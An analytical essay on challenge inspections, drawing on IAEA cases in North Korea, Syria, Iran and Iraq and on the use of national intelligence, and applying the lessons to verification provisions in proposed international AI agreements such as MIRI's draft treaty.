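Blix first tried to avoid a special inspection. At a meeting that began in Vienna on 30 November, he asked to see the building again and to visit the newly covered site. He cited an earlier North Korean invitation to visit any site, because he thought using it would be "less dramatic" than a special inspection. The North Koreans did not refuse but said that taking samples would not be normal. After two more months of messages and visits, the agency formally requested records that might explain the inconsistencies and access to both sites to take samples.

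The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives the dates up to April, and its *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) covers later events.

| Date in 1993 | Days after the request | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | 0 | The agency requests a special inspection. |
| 15 February | 6 | North Korea offers more talks but no access to the sites. |
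| 25 February | 16 | The Board calls access "essential and urgent". |
| 12 March | 31 | North Korea announces that it will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. |
| 1 April | 51 | The Board finds North Korea in non-compliance and reports it to the Security Council. |
| 11 May | 91 | The Security Council calls on North Korea to comply. |
| 11 June | 122 | North Korea suspends its withdrawal, a day before it would have taken effect. |

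The Board acted quickly once it had the request, and it did not have to prove that North Korea was building a bomb. On 1 April it found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement by refusing the inspection, and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. Any inspection agreement has to settle whether refusal counts as a breach. Because it did here, North Korea could not avoid a finding by withholding the evidence.

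North Korea gave several reasons for refusing. It said both sites were military and had no nuclear purpose, and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. It also objected to Team Spirit, an American and South Korean military exercise during which North Korea declared a "state of semi-war", and accused agency officials of joining a plot by a hostile country.

The agency had a good answer to the first objection, which was that if a military label were enough to keep inspectors out, any state could protect a nuclear site by moving some army vehicles into it. The agency also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take their samples. On the use of intelligence, it replied that its doubts had come from North Korea's own plutonium and waste, and that it could not then ignore information about where more waste might be. This is a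 persuasive defence of the suspicion itself, but it is less reassuring about the choice of sites, since an unfriendly government had supplied the images. A visit could have quickly resolved that concern, as it had for the site that the agency dropped.

The Security Council's resolution did not change North Korea's position. The country said that suspending its withdrawal from the treaty gave it a unique status that required it to accept only enough inspection to maintain the "continuity of safeguards". In August 1993 inspectors could do only part of their work. At talks in September, the North Koreans demanded that the agency apologise, cancel its resolutions and hold the responsible staff to account.

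By December Blix had to report that safeguards no longer gave meaningful assurance even about the plants North Korea had declared. The agency's request to see two more sites was only part of the reason it had lost access to the declared ones, since North Korea was also using access as a bargaining chip in its talks with the United States. But the agency depended on the state's cooperation for its routine work, and requesting a special inspection gave the state an occasion to withdraw that cooperation.

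### How the reactor's history was lost

The fuel in the experimental reactor offered another way to check the declaration. North Korea said the rods were the original load, in place since the reactor started operating in 1986. Measurements of the rods should show whether they had been there that long. If the operators had secretly replaced the core, the earlier fuel could have supplied undeclared plutonium.

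The agency needed to select particular rods as they came out, keep them separate and seal them for later measurement, as it had explained to North Korea in February 1993. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), North Korea announced on 19 April 1994 that it would refuel the reactor soon, and on 12 May that it had already begun.

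Inspectors went to Nyongbyon and asked the operators to wait, but the operators refused. Talks from 25 to 27 May also failed. By then the agency thought it had only days left to secure the rods properly. On 30 May the president of the Security Council urged North Korea to preserve the possibility of measuring the rods. The agency proposed three ways to do so and found no technical or safety reason against any of them. North Korea proposed another method, which the agency rejected because it would not have revealed whether this was the first core. Early in June Blix reported that the opportunity had been irreversibly lost.

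Inspectors kept watching the discharged fuel rods and were reasonably confident that nobody had diverted them. But North Korea had destroyed the record of where each rod had been in the core, which was the best remaining evidence about fuel that might have left the reactor years earlier. It did this through an ordinary operation at a declared plant, while inspectors were in the country. A state under suspicion can therefore defeat an investigation without touching the sites that inspectors have asked to see.

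On 10 June the Board suspended all the agency's technical aid to North Korea except medical aid. Three days later North Korea left the agency. A visit by former American president Jimmy Carter helped calm the crisis, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its main plutonium facilities and eventually dismantle them, in return for modern power reactors. IAEA inspectors could monitor the freeze, but North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until the new reactors were about to receive their key nuclear components.

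The United States thus gained a check on future plutonium production and accepted a long delay in learning about past production. This was defensible because a freeze prevented further production, while access to the waste could only have revealed what had already happened. But the delay became permanent. According to the IAEA, 17 rounds of technical talks made no progress on the key issues. In 2000 the agency estimated that checking the original declaration would take three to four years, and North Korea refused to discuss a programme for doing it. In December 2002, after accusations of a secret uranium programme and the suspension of American-backed oil deliveries, North Korea ended the freeze, cut the agency's seals and expelled its inspectors.

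### Syria's destroyed reactor and the reluctance to ask

Special inspections had a bad reputation even before North Korea refused one. The former inspector in PNNL's account recalls nobody used them because people felt any state facing one "was being suspected of something". Romania's request might have made the measure seem more ordinary, but North Korea's refusal soon tied it to a nuclear crisis.

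Syria gave the IAEA another occasion to use a special inspection. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern desert that the United States identified as a nearly completed reactor. Syria denied this, cleared the ruins, allowed IAEA inspectors one visit in June 2008 and then refused to let them return. It had not accepted the Additional Protocol, which would have given the agency easier access to undeclared locations.

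In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, Olli Heinonen (2010), who had recently stepped down as the agency's head of safeguards, argued that the circumstances "cry out for" a special inspection and that the agency's reluctance was damaging its authority. In 2011, without a special inspection, the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

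This caution can be defended. A refused request would have exposed the agency's weakness again, and by 2010 Syria had had three years to remove evidence. The request would also have added little to the agency's powers, because its staff could already ask for access informally and the Board could already find a breach on other evidence. They had no way to force Syria to grant access, and paragraphs 73 and 77 do not provide one.

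Heinonen's argument is strongest on timing. Informal requests can go on for years, because each unanswered letter leads to another. A formal request makes it much harder for a state to avoid a clear answer. The Board found North Korea in breach 51 days after the agency's request, but it didn't find Syria in breach until nearly four years after the bombing. The two cases differ in many ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that avoiding the formal procedure in Syria delayed the finding.

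### Iran's undeclared sites and bombed plants

The IAEA has two overlapping disputes with Iran. The older one concerns uranium particles that inspectors found at several places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. In a 2022 resolution, the agency's Board noted the director general's concern that undeclared nuclear material had been present at these places and that the agency did not know where it was (IAEA, 2022). Western officials suspect the particles are further evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, according to Daily Sabah's *Nuclear watchdog refers Iran to UNSC for first time in 2 decades*. Iran says its nuclear programme is entirely peaceful.

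On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated with this investigation. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States later joined in. The war lasted 12 days, and the agency has had no access to key Iranian nuclear facilities since. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites.

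The newer dispute is over what remains at the bombed facilities. Before the first attacks, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. A bomb typically needs uranium enriched to about 90%, while the 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 3.67%. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify what happened to the stockpile, and the longer inspectors stay away, the harder it becomes to reconstruct its movements.

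In June 2026 the Board demanded access and an account of the uranium but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026). It referred Iran on 9 September. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reported 23 votes in favour and three against, from Russia, China and Niger, with eight abstentions. It was the first referral of Iran in 20 years.

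The Council met on 27 October. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told it that Iran was legally obliged to grant access to all relevant facilities and material. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that most observers regarded the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions.

Iran mainly argues that normal inspections are impossible while other countries threaten to bomb the sites inspectors would visit. In August its atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, said inspectors could not enter damaged sites until a procedure for wartime inspections was approved (Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In November Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the Board that Iran would consider each request separately in light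 of security conditions. He suggested that information from inspections could help Iran's enemies plan new strikes, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*. He also claimed that Iran had a legal right to suspend its safeguards obligations, though it had not yet done so.

The fear of helping an attacker deserves to be taken seriously. It reflects the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, in which the agency needs to know where the enriched uranium is, but an attacker could use the same information to bomb it. The agency must keep safeguards information confidential, but a state that has just been attacked may not want to rely on that promise. Najafi offered no proof that inspectors had helped to plan the earlier strikes, but his concern does not depend on such proof.

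However, the agency was asking about the uranium particles years before the attacks of June 2025, and Iran's failure to answer led to the non-compliance finding that preceded the first strike. Iran's argument about wartime conditions is much stronger for the bombed plants than for these older questions, many of which it could address with documents and explanations.

Paragraph 76 of the standard safeguards agreement also provides for emergencies. If a state concludes that "unusual circumstances" require extended limits on access, it and the agency must promptly make arrangements that still let the agency do its job. Eslami's demand for a wartime procedure resembles this provision, but the paragraph requires a joint arrangement and does not let the state keep inspectors out for as long as it likes. A reasonable arrangement might delay visits to dangerous buildings while allowing the agency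 to verify the uranium somewhere safer. Iran would still have to reveal where some of the uranium was, which may be the concession it is least willing to make.

It is unclear whether anyone formally proposed a special inspection in Iran. A request could specify the places and records the agency needed and start a definite round of consultations. But Iran has already rejected the Board's demands for access, and the Board has found a breach and referred it to the Security Council. If the agency requested a special inspection, it would face the same refusal and the same two vetoes.

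## National intelligence as a trigger and the protection of its sources

The IAEA found from its own samples that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but learned where to look for the missing waste from another government's satellites. Suspicions about hidden sites often depend on this kind of help, because inspectors do not run spies or intercept telephone calls. Governments that do have good reason to keep their methods secret, since sharing a photograph reveals what their cameras can see and quoting a conversation reveals that they were listening. Yet other governments have little reason to believe an accusation they can't examine, particularly when it comes from an enemy of the accused state. A government may therefore withhold its best evidence for an inspection from the people who have to approve it.

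### The closed session on North Korea

In February 1993 Blix needed the Board's support for his special inspection. According to the IAEA, agency experts showed the Board the satellite pictures in a closed session during its meeting of 22–25 February, along with a detailed account of the mismatched plutonium and waste. The former inspector in PNNL's account recalls that the Board had never seen such a presentation about one member state, and he believes the pictures were enough to win its approval. The Board adopted its resolution without a vote.

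Blix told the Security Council only that the information came from "a third party". Fischer (1997) names the United States as the source in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from a history that the agency published. He considered the episode a useful precedent for giving the IAEA access to national intelligence.

The pictures only had to show that two places were worth visiting, not that North Korea had lied. A Board member who distrusted American intelligence could still trust the sample results. The agency's staff could also interpret the pictures independently, because one site closely resembled a waste site outside Baghdad that they knew from their work in Iraq.

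The United States probably lost little by sharing the satellite pictures. Some showed one building at different stages of construction, so North Korea could infer that American satellites had been watching for some time, but it had probably assumed that already. It could hide future work more carefully but not stop the satellites from passing overhead.

### How Iraq's inspectors became suspects

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Inspectors could go anywhere and receive information from national intelligence agencies, as Blix told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), Britain's investigation into the 2003 war.

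UNSCOM depended heavily on a few governments. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by its successor UNMOVIC, governments lent UNSCOM almost all of its staff and continued to pay them. Member states supplied satellite images that they had already interpreted, and the United States lent a U-2 spy plane painted in UN colours. Blix said that UNSCOM's teams passed through an American base in Bahrain, where they received briefings on their way into Iraq and reported on their way out.

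Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States and barred its American employees, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The accusation was at least partly true. Blix told the inquiry that some inspectors came from intelligence services and worked for both employers, though he did not know how often this happened. Iraq also had an obvious motive for making the accusation, since it had hidden its biological weapons programme from the inspectors until 1995. Iraq stopped cooperating in October 1998, and UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors that December, shortly before American and British air strikes. They never returned.

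Blix took charge of the replacement body, UNMOVIC, in March 2000. He wanted to keep receiving intelligence without serving the agencies that supplied it. His inspectors had UN contracts, came from a wider range of countries, and travelled through Cyprus instead of the American base. UNMOVIC still accepted pictures from governments but also bought commercial satellite images with a resolution of 60 centimetres.

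Blix's main rule was that "the traffic is one way", meaning that governments could pass information to the inspectors but had no claim on what the inspectors learned. He admitted to some flexibility, and thought his staff had probably told governments whether their tips had led to anything. This exception was sensible because a government that never hears the result cannot tell which of its informants are unreliable. But even a short answer gives the government some information about what is inside a foreign building.

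### Tips that led nowhere

Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that UN inspectors had never visited. The United States had assigned between 12 and 18 people from the CIA and other agencies to support the inspectors, according to *The Lead-up to Renewed Inspections*, part of a congressional report.

In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, recorded in June 2003, Blix said that his teams had gone to many sites named by intelligence agencies around the world but found something at only three, and that none of the finds concerned weapons of mass destruction. One was a cache of documents, which may have been papers that a scientist had taken home. That month he also said that many of the CIA's tips "did not really square", the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported.

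Some people alleged that the United States had kept its best information from the inspectors. Blix complained early on about a lack of intelligence, but by January 2003 he thought the number of tips was adequate and the problem was their quality. The search after the invasion supports his view, because American forces could go wherever they liked and by June had found no banned weapons either.

Many of the tips came from defectors, who may tell their hosts what they think their hosts want to hear. But some give accurate information, as Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, did when he fled to Jordan in 1995 and confirmed that Iraq had had a biological weapons programme. Even he led inspectors to documents about past work, not to hidden weapons.

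Each empty site should have made the governments that supplied the tips less confident. Suppose an official is 80% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and thinks each tip has a 10% chance of leading inspectors to some of them if they exist. After 20 visits that find nothing, the official should be only about 33% sure. The drop should be smaller if all 20 tips came from the same few defectors, because the failures would then mostly discredit the defectors.

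Blix warned the Security Council against assuming that weapons existed just because they were unaccounted for. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, written by a former deputy in the IAEA's Iraq team, calls disregarding the inspectors a fatal mistake. The inspectors could not have proved that Iraq had no weapons, but they had tested the specific claims that governments were willing to share, and the claims repeatedly failed those tests.

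### The Iranian archive and Turquzabad

A tip about Iran proved far more accurate. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel made some of them public. That September, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a second secret warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of the city. IAEA inspectors later found uranium particles produced by human activity in samples they took there.

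Turquzabad thus became one of the undeclared sites in the agency's older dispute with Iran. According to UN News' *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog*, Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that Turquzabad and two other sites, Varamin and Marivan, had been part of an organised nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

The samples largely removed the need to trust Israel. Iran could call the documents forgeries, but uranium that the agency had found itself was much harder to explain away. Israel could also name the warehouse without saying who had told it what was inside.

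However, announcing the location publicly alerted Iran at the same time as the inspectors, so Iran could start removing whatever was there. Laboratories still detected uranium, but particles reveal little about the original quantity. The samples also confirmed only part of Israel's case, because uranium at one warehouse does not show that everything in the archive is genuine, or that Israel released the documents that would have helped Iran.

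### Protecting a source without losing the evidence

The simplest way for a government to protect its source is to give inspectors only a location. They can then inspect the site without knowing whether the tip came from a camera or a spy. This works when there are many ways to learn about the site. If only a dozen people know about a laboratory under an office block, the address alone suggests that one of them has talked.

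If the accuser gives only a location, the council also has no evidence to judge. This matters less under the chemical treaty's red-light rule, because the accuser does not need the Council's approval, though its request must still explain the suspicion. Under a green-light rule, members would have to vote for an inspection on the accuser's word, and many would refuse after the faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons.

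The accuser can sometimes replace secret evidence with public evidence. The journalist Leonard Doyle reported in the *Independent* that researchers at King's College London had bought commercial satellite pictures of the Nyongbyon complex for £1,500 each. By comparing one from 1986 with another from 1990, they saw extensive construction at the suspected plutonium plant. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) shows that outside analysts still monitor the waste site that IAEA inspectors never got to sample. A government can avoid revealing a secret picture by telling such analysts where to look with commercial satellites.

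Publicly available images, like secret ones, show only the outside of a building. Physical samples are much stronger evidence, but inspectors usually need access to collect them. North Korea admitted inspectors to its declared plants, and Iran let them into Turquzabad. A state that refuses all access can prevent the agency from getting the evidence that would justify access.

Another option is for a few trusted officials in the inspectorate to vet tips. A Washington Institute report, written before UNMOVIC's inspections began, says that only its chairman and his intelligence officer received information from governments. They were to compare each tip with other sources, and could check new satellite images against an archive of 14,000 older ones. They would pass the tips they considered valid to the chief of operations, who would inform the chief inspector for the relevant field.

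A small group is less likely to leak, but it has fewer people to notice a mistake. Its members can ask a government how it knows something but cannot make it answer. Two governments may seem to confirm each other when both are relying on the same defector. UNMOVIC's record suggests that vetting filtered out few bad tips, though partly because war was approaching. Its own review describes tremendous pressure to carry out as many inspections as possible and to follow every lead.

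The accuser can also show its evidence privately to a few members of the council. This exposes the source to fewer people than the 1993 presentation to the whole Board did, but the other members must then trust those who saw the evidence. Few of them will be convinced if only the accuser's allies attend the briefing, while any allies of the suspect who attend may leak what they see. Some neutral governments would have to be present to persuade many of the other members, and the accuser may not trust those governments with its best evidence.

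Governments choose what to report, and none of these methods corrects for that. They watch their rivals more closely than their friends, so even accurate tips will direct inspectors to some states and spare others. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that IAEA inspectors had traditionally thought of themselves as airport security staff, who search everyone the same way, rather than police, who concentrate on high-crime areas. Inspectors who depend on national intelligence are closer to police, with a few governments deciding where they look.

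A government might also plant a false tip to get inspectors into a rival's secret site. A violator could plant one about itself, so that a failed inspection makes the next accusation less believable. Officials who vet tips could guard against this by recording how each government's tips turned out. The record would not expose a first lie, but a government that expected to need the inspectors again would have more to lose from lying.

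### Finding a hidden data centre from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines what states could learn about banned AI work without the suspect's consent. They could use satellites to look for large cooling units and deliveries of computing equipment, and infrared cameras to detect the heat that chips give off. The suspected state could try to hide a data centre by building it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water or putting it inside a power plant.

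Satellites would be better at finding an undeclared building than an undeclared training run. Two data centres may look the same from above even if one is training a banned model and the other is serving customers. An AI inspectorate would also struggle to repeat what the IAEA did at Turquzabad, because a computation leaves no particles for a laboratory to identify. The best evidence would be in logs and memory that the suspect controls and may be able to erase.

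Procurement records can also point to undeclared chips. Customs officials might notice that a region is importing far more AI chips than its declared data centres need, and banks could report large purchases through unfamiliar companies. A violator could avoid detection by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips. Still, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Few companies are involved in making the chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, each of which may look ordinary. But a record of missing chips does not show where they are or what they are being used for.

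Intercepted communications could fill those gaps. A message might include the size of a run, its start date or an instruction to leave it out of the declaration. This could be the hardest evidence for a government to share, because a developer that sees its own words in an accusation can work out which channel is insecure and stop using it. Messages are also easier to forge than buildings, so a sceptical council would want to see the original and know how the accuser got it, the details the accuser would least want to reveal.

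### Why insiders are easier to expose

Employees may know what a run was for and whether somebody altered the logs afterwards. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work and could test a wide range of claims, including claims about development practices that satellites could not check.

Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting and paying people who report violations. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million for misusing customers' money, and three people who had reported the misuse later shared $83 million, a fifth of that sum. An international inspectorate would find this scheme hard to copy, because it could not easily fine a government and would have to pay rewards from its own budget.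 It also could not protect an employee who still lived in the accused country. Large rewards might also attract false reports, although paying only for information that inspectors confirm would limit this.

The greater danger is that the employer identifies the insider who gave the tip, because its details can show who could have known them. Disclosing a satellite picture carries less risk, since the suspect probably knew about the satellite already and it remains in orbit afterward.

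The details that make a tip convincing to a council also make its source easy to find. Suppose 400 people at a laboratory know that it has an undeclared cluster of chips. Thirty of them know when a banned run began and 20 know how much computation it used, but only six know both. A tip that gives only the cluster's address leaves the laboratory with 400 suspects, but adding the start date and the amount of computation reduces that to six. The laboratory may then check its access records and find that only two of the six opened the relevant file that month.

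Wasil and colleagues note that a cheat could reduce the risk of whistleblowing by keeping its organisation small. Employees would also know that a whistleblower would be easier to identify in a small organisation.

Regular interviews could give an informant some cover. Wasil and colleagues propose them as a way to reach staff whose employer blocks contact with inspectors. If inspectors speak privately to dozens of employees every few months, any one conversation attracts less attention. But privacy alone may not make people feel safe. When IAEA inspectors in Iraq arranged to see people alone in 2003, those people asked to have the conversations taped, presumably so they could show the authorities what they had said. Only two eventually agreed to talk in private without a tape.

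Inspectors can also give an informant away by how they use the tip. If they ask a laboratory for one cluster's logs from one night, its managers will realise that someone has told the inspectors about that night. Asking for three months of logs from every cluster would hide the tip much better, but it would also show the inspectors far more of the laboratory's unrelated work, which managed access is meant to prevent. The host could reasonably object that the request goes beyond the allegation, and the inspectors could not explain why they needed the other logs without endangering their source.

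## Draft AI agreements with challenge inspections

No government has signed an AI agreement under which a tip could lead to an inspection, but researchers have drafted rules for one. The fullest drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task).

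### Two drafts with different councils

MIRI's draft treaty exists in two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters say that they are not policymakers and that many of their numbers are guesses. The other version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), came out in November 2025 and gives far more power to the United States and China.

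Both versions would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the leading edge in August 2025. States would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and accept continuous monitoring of it. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to submit their training code in advance and provide copies of the model on request. Inspectors would therefore see code and weights routinely, and challenge inspections would mainly give them access to undeclared sites.

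| | Chemical treaty | Online draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 41 members | 15 members | United States and China at first |
| Decision | Goes ahead unless 31 members vote against it | Needs a majority in favour | Needs both countries in favour |
| Longest wait for access | 120 hours after notice | 24 hours after the call for an inspection | 24 hours after the call for an inspection |
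| Searches at exits | Vehicles, but not private cars or people on foot | People and vehicles | People and vehicles |
| Inspectors | Director-General chooses; no citizens of either side | Both sides approve | Both sides approve |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in one party's territory | 20 in one party's territory |

### "Credible information" and the vote

*Article X* of the draft agreement in If Anyone Builds It would let a new International Superintelligence Agency inspect a suspected site "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". These activities include early steps towards superintelligence, such as a banned training run or a hidden cluster of chips. The information could come from a government's intelligence agencies or from a whistleblower. Member states would have to offer whistleblowers asylum.

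The draft does not define "credible" and leaves the judgment to the agency's Executive Council. Under the chemical treaty, an accuser must attach its information to the request, but nobody weighs it before the inspectors set out. The MIRI standard would filter out weak and malicious accusations. It would also force accusers to share evidence with the governments whose votes they need, which could expose their sources.

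The draft improves on the chemical treaty in one respect, because the Council could also act on an analysis by the agency's Information Consolidation division, so no government would have to make the accusation. That would remove the fear of retaliation and some of the diplomatic strain that may have discouraged states from requesting chemical inspections.

The vote is a bigger obstacle. Article III of *If Anyone Builds It* gives the five permanent members of the UN Security Council permanent seats on its own Council and fills the other ten by election. Nobody has a veto, but an inspection needs a majority, which means eight votes if abstaining members count toward the total. Eight governments could therefore stop an inspection by abstaining. Under the chemical treaty's red-light rule, the same Council would need 12 votes to stop an inspection, so it would go ahead if four members declined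 to vote against it. Neither article bars the accused state from voting.

This green-light rule fits badly with MIRI's view of the danger. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If a single missed violation could be fatal, the Council should tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing one, and a red-light rule would do that better. The best defence of the MIRI rule is that powerful states may refuse to join an agreement that lets any member send inspectors into their territory.

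The November 2025 paper goes much further to satisfy the two most powerful states. It cites the right to request an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model, but its Council begins with only the United States and China and acts by consensus, so either country could reject the other's request.

The two powers would have to rely mostly on other checks to verify each other's compliance. Each would run its own verification effort, with full access to everything the agreement's technical body learned, and inspectors representing both would have to approve every monitored training run in person. Challenge inspections would be useful mainly against third countries, and only when neither power wanted to protect the suspected country.

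Both drafts also require a state to get the Council's approval to inspect a suspected site, but not to attack it. Article XII would let a state with "credible evidence" of a violation sabotage or bomb AI facilities if the action is necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the state should first try other measures, such as sanctions, but inspection is not among the examples listed. A government that failed to win approval for an inspection might therefore use force over a doubt that inspectors could have settled. Requiring it to request an inspection first, except in an emergency, would reduce that danger.

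### Access within a day

The case for speed is stronger for AI than for chemical weapons, because a banned training run can be short. A run of C operations on N chips takes

C / (N × r × u) seconds

where r is the number of operations a chip can do each second and u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the 10^24 limit in about 56 hours. If the host received notice as the run began, inspectors on the slowest chemical timetable could arrive more than two and a half days after it had finished. With access in 24 hours, they could find it still running.

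However, the 24 hours begin only when the agency calls for an inspection, and Article X sets no deadline for the Council's decision. Article III requires a vote after 24 hours without consensus, but this rule appears among the provisions on technical changes and may not cover inspections. An accuser could also ask the suspect for an explanation first. The suspect would have five days to answer, half the time the chemical treaty allows. With the 24 hours for access, it could have six days' warning. The drafts don't require this step, and an accuser worried about a running cluster should skip it.

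Quick access also gives an honest host little time to protect unrelated secrets, and Article X has no provision for managed access. It contains no procedure for negotiating a perimeter, no list of things the host may cover and no duty for the host to address the suspicion by other means when it covers something. It requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and to pass on only what is relevant. The host would therefore have to trust inspectors with secrets that the chemical treaty would let it keep out of their sight. The paper suggests less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive data centres, but only for routine monitoring of declared ones.

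During the 24 hours, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves, on foot or in a vehicle. This closes a gap in the chemical treaty that would let an employee carry out a portable drive. The searches would also catch small clusters being moved, since three servers with eight H100s each would exceed the declaration limit and fit in a van. However, foreign officials might search ordinary staff without suspecting them personally, which some countries' constitutions may not allow. The draft, like the chemical treaty, also does not cover data sent over a network.

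The online draft lets officials from the agency or any member state conduct the search. That could include the accuser's own officials, whom the chemical treaty bars from the inspection team.

### Approved inspectors and a yearly quota

Both the host and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. This gives the host less reason to fear spies and the requesting state less reason to dismiss a clean report. The rule also permits experts from the requesting state if the host accepts them.

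A host could stall by rejecting names, so the agency would keep lists of approved inspectors ready. These lists might be short. If two states each rejected half of a pool of 200 inspectors at random, about 50 would remain. Rivals would probably reject people for opposite reasons and leave far fewer. The draft also does not specify who approves the team in the accuser's place when the agency's own analysis prompted the inspection.

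The chemical weapons negotiators rejected quotas partly because some feared they would make an exceptional measure seem normal. MIRI's limit of 20 inspections a year suggests that its drafters expect regular use. The limit is nearly three times the number the United States wanted for a nuclear test ban in 1963. A quota protects a state from harassment and limits how much foreigners can learn about it, but a state that wanted to cheat might wait until the year's inspections had run out. The limit is also the same for a country with hundreds of data centres as for one with three.

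A quota would make more sense under a red-light rule, where a hostile state could demand one inspection after another, than under MIRI's proposal, where the Council has to approve each one. The Council could raise the limit in an emergency, by majority vote in the online draft and with the agreement of both the United States and China in the paper.

### Reciprocal warning

Daley's August 2026 proposal would require much less of the two countries. They could develop AI as fast as they liked, provided they declared their largest training runs and let the other side monitor them. Each would then have warning of what its rival was doing. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a limit on capability, but a useful one.

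National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A joint technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat would request managed access. An inspection could begin with a discrepancy the secretariat itself had found, as the IAEA's did in North Korea. But the proposal is less detailed than MIRI's treaty text and sets no voting rule, standard of evidence or deadline for access.

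Daley thinks the bargain could work only if neither country expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A country that believed it was about to gain a lasting advantage would lose by warning its rival.

Even with a shared interest in warning, he expects monitoring to create a feedback loop. A state restricts access to its records because it fears they will reveal more than whether it has complied. The other side then has more doubt and asks for more access, which renews the first state's fear. Better AI makes this worse because it can extract more secrets from the same records, including old ones that the monitor has stored. A technically stronger monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

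Domestic opponents can speed up the loop by treating any remaining doubt as disqualifying. Daley cites the debate over a nuclear test ban. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out. Daley expects similar arguments over what size of secret training run an AI agreement must be able to detect, and how quickly.

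Daley does not estimate how strong the loop would be, but the outcome depends heavily on its strength. Suppose a state first withholds 10% of the records it had planned to share, and each new demand leads it to withhold half as much as in the previous round. The total withheld (10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on) approaches 20%. If each round is instead nine tenths the size of the one before, the total approaches 100%, leaving the monitor with almost nothing.

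In Iraq, spying by some inspectors and obstruction by the government each led to more of the other until the inspectors left. The chemical weapons negotiators faced the same conflict between access and secrecy but reached an agreement, partly because they fixed in advance what a host could protect and what it had to provide in return. The cycle of spying and obstruction is therefore a serious risk but not inevitable, and clear rules on secrets seem to weaken it.

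### Filterability

Daley's main remedy is filterability, his term for the requirement that a monitoring system separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected state check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He does not think it is enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they should not have seen.

A filter that reports only whether a training run stayed below the agreed limit could still leak information about the run's size. If the monitor could choose a different limit for each question, each answer could halve the range of possible sizes, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original. Daley therefore wants the technical body to test what a system reveals when someone questions it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data. It should also limit how long anyone may keep the records.

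He cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but accepts that nobody has shown this can be done for a whole agreement against a hostile state. A filter also cannot control what intelligence agencies learn from satellites or job advertisements, and it can hide violations as well as secrets. The chemical inspectors' blinding software, for example, would have hidden an unlisted nerve agent. Similarly, a system that reported only the size of a training run would miss a developer that had found a more efficient way to train.

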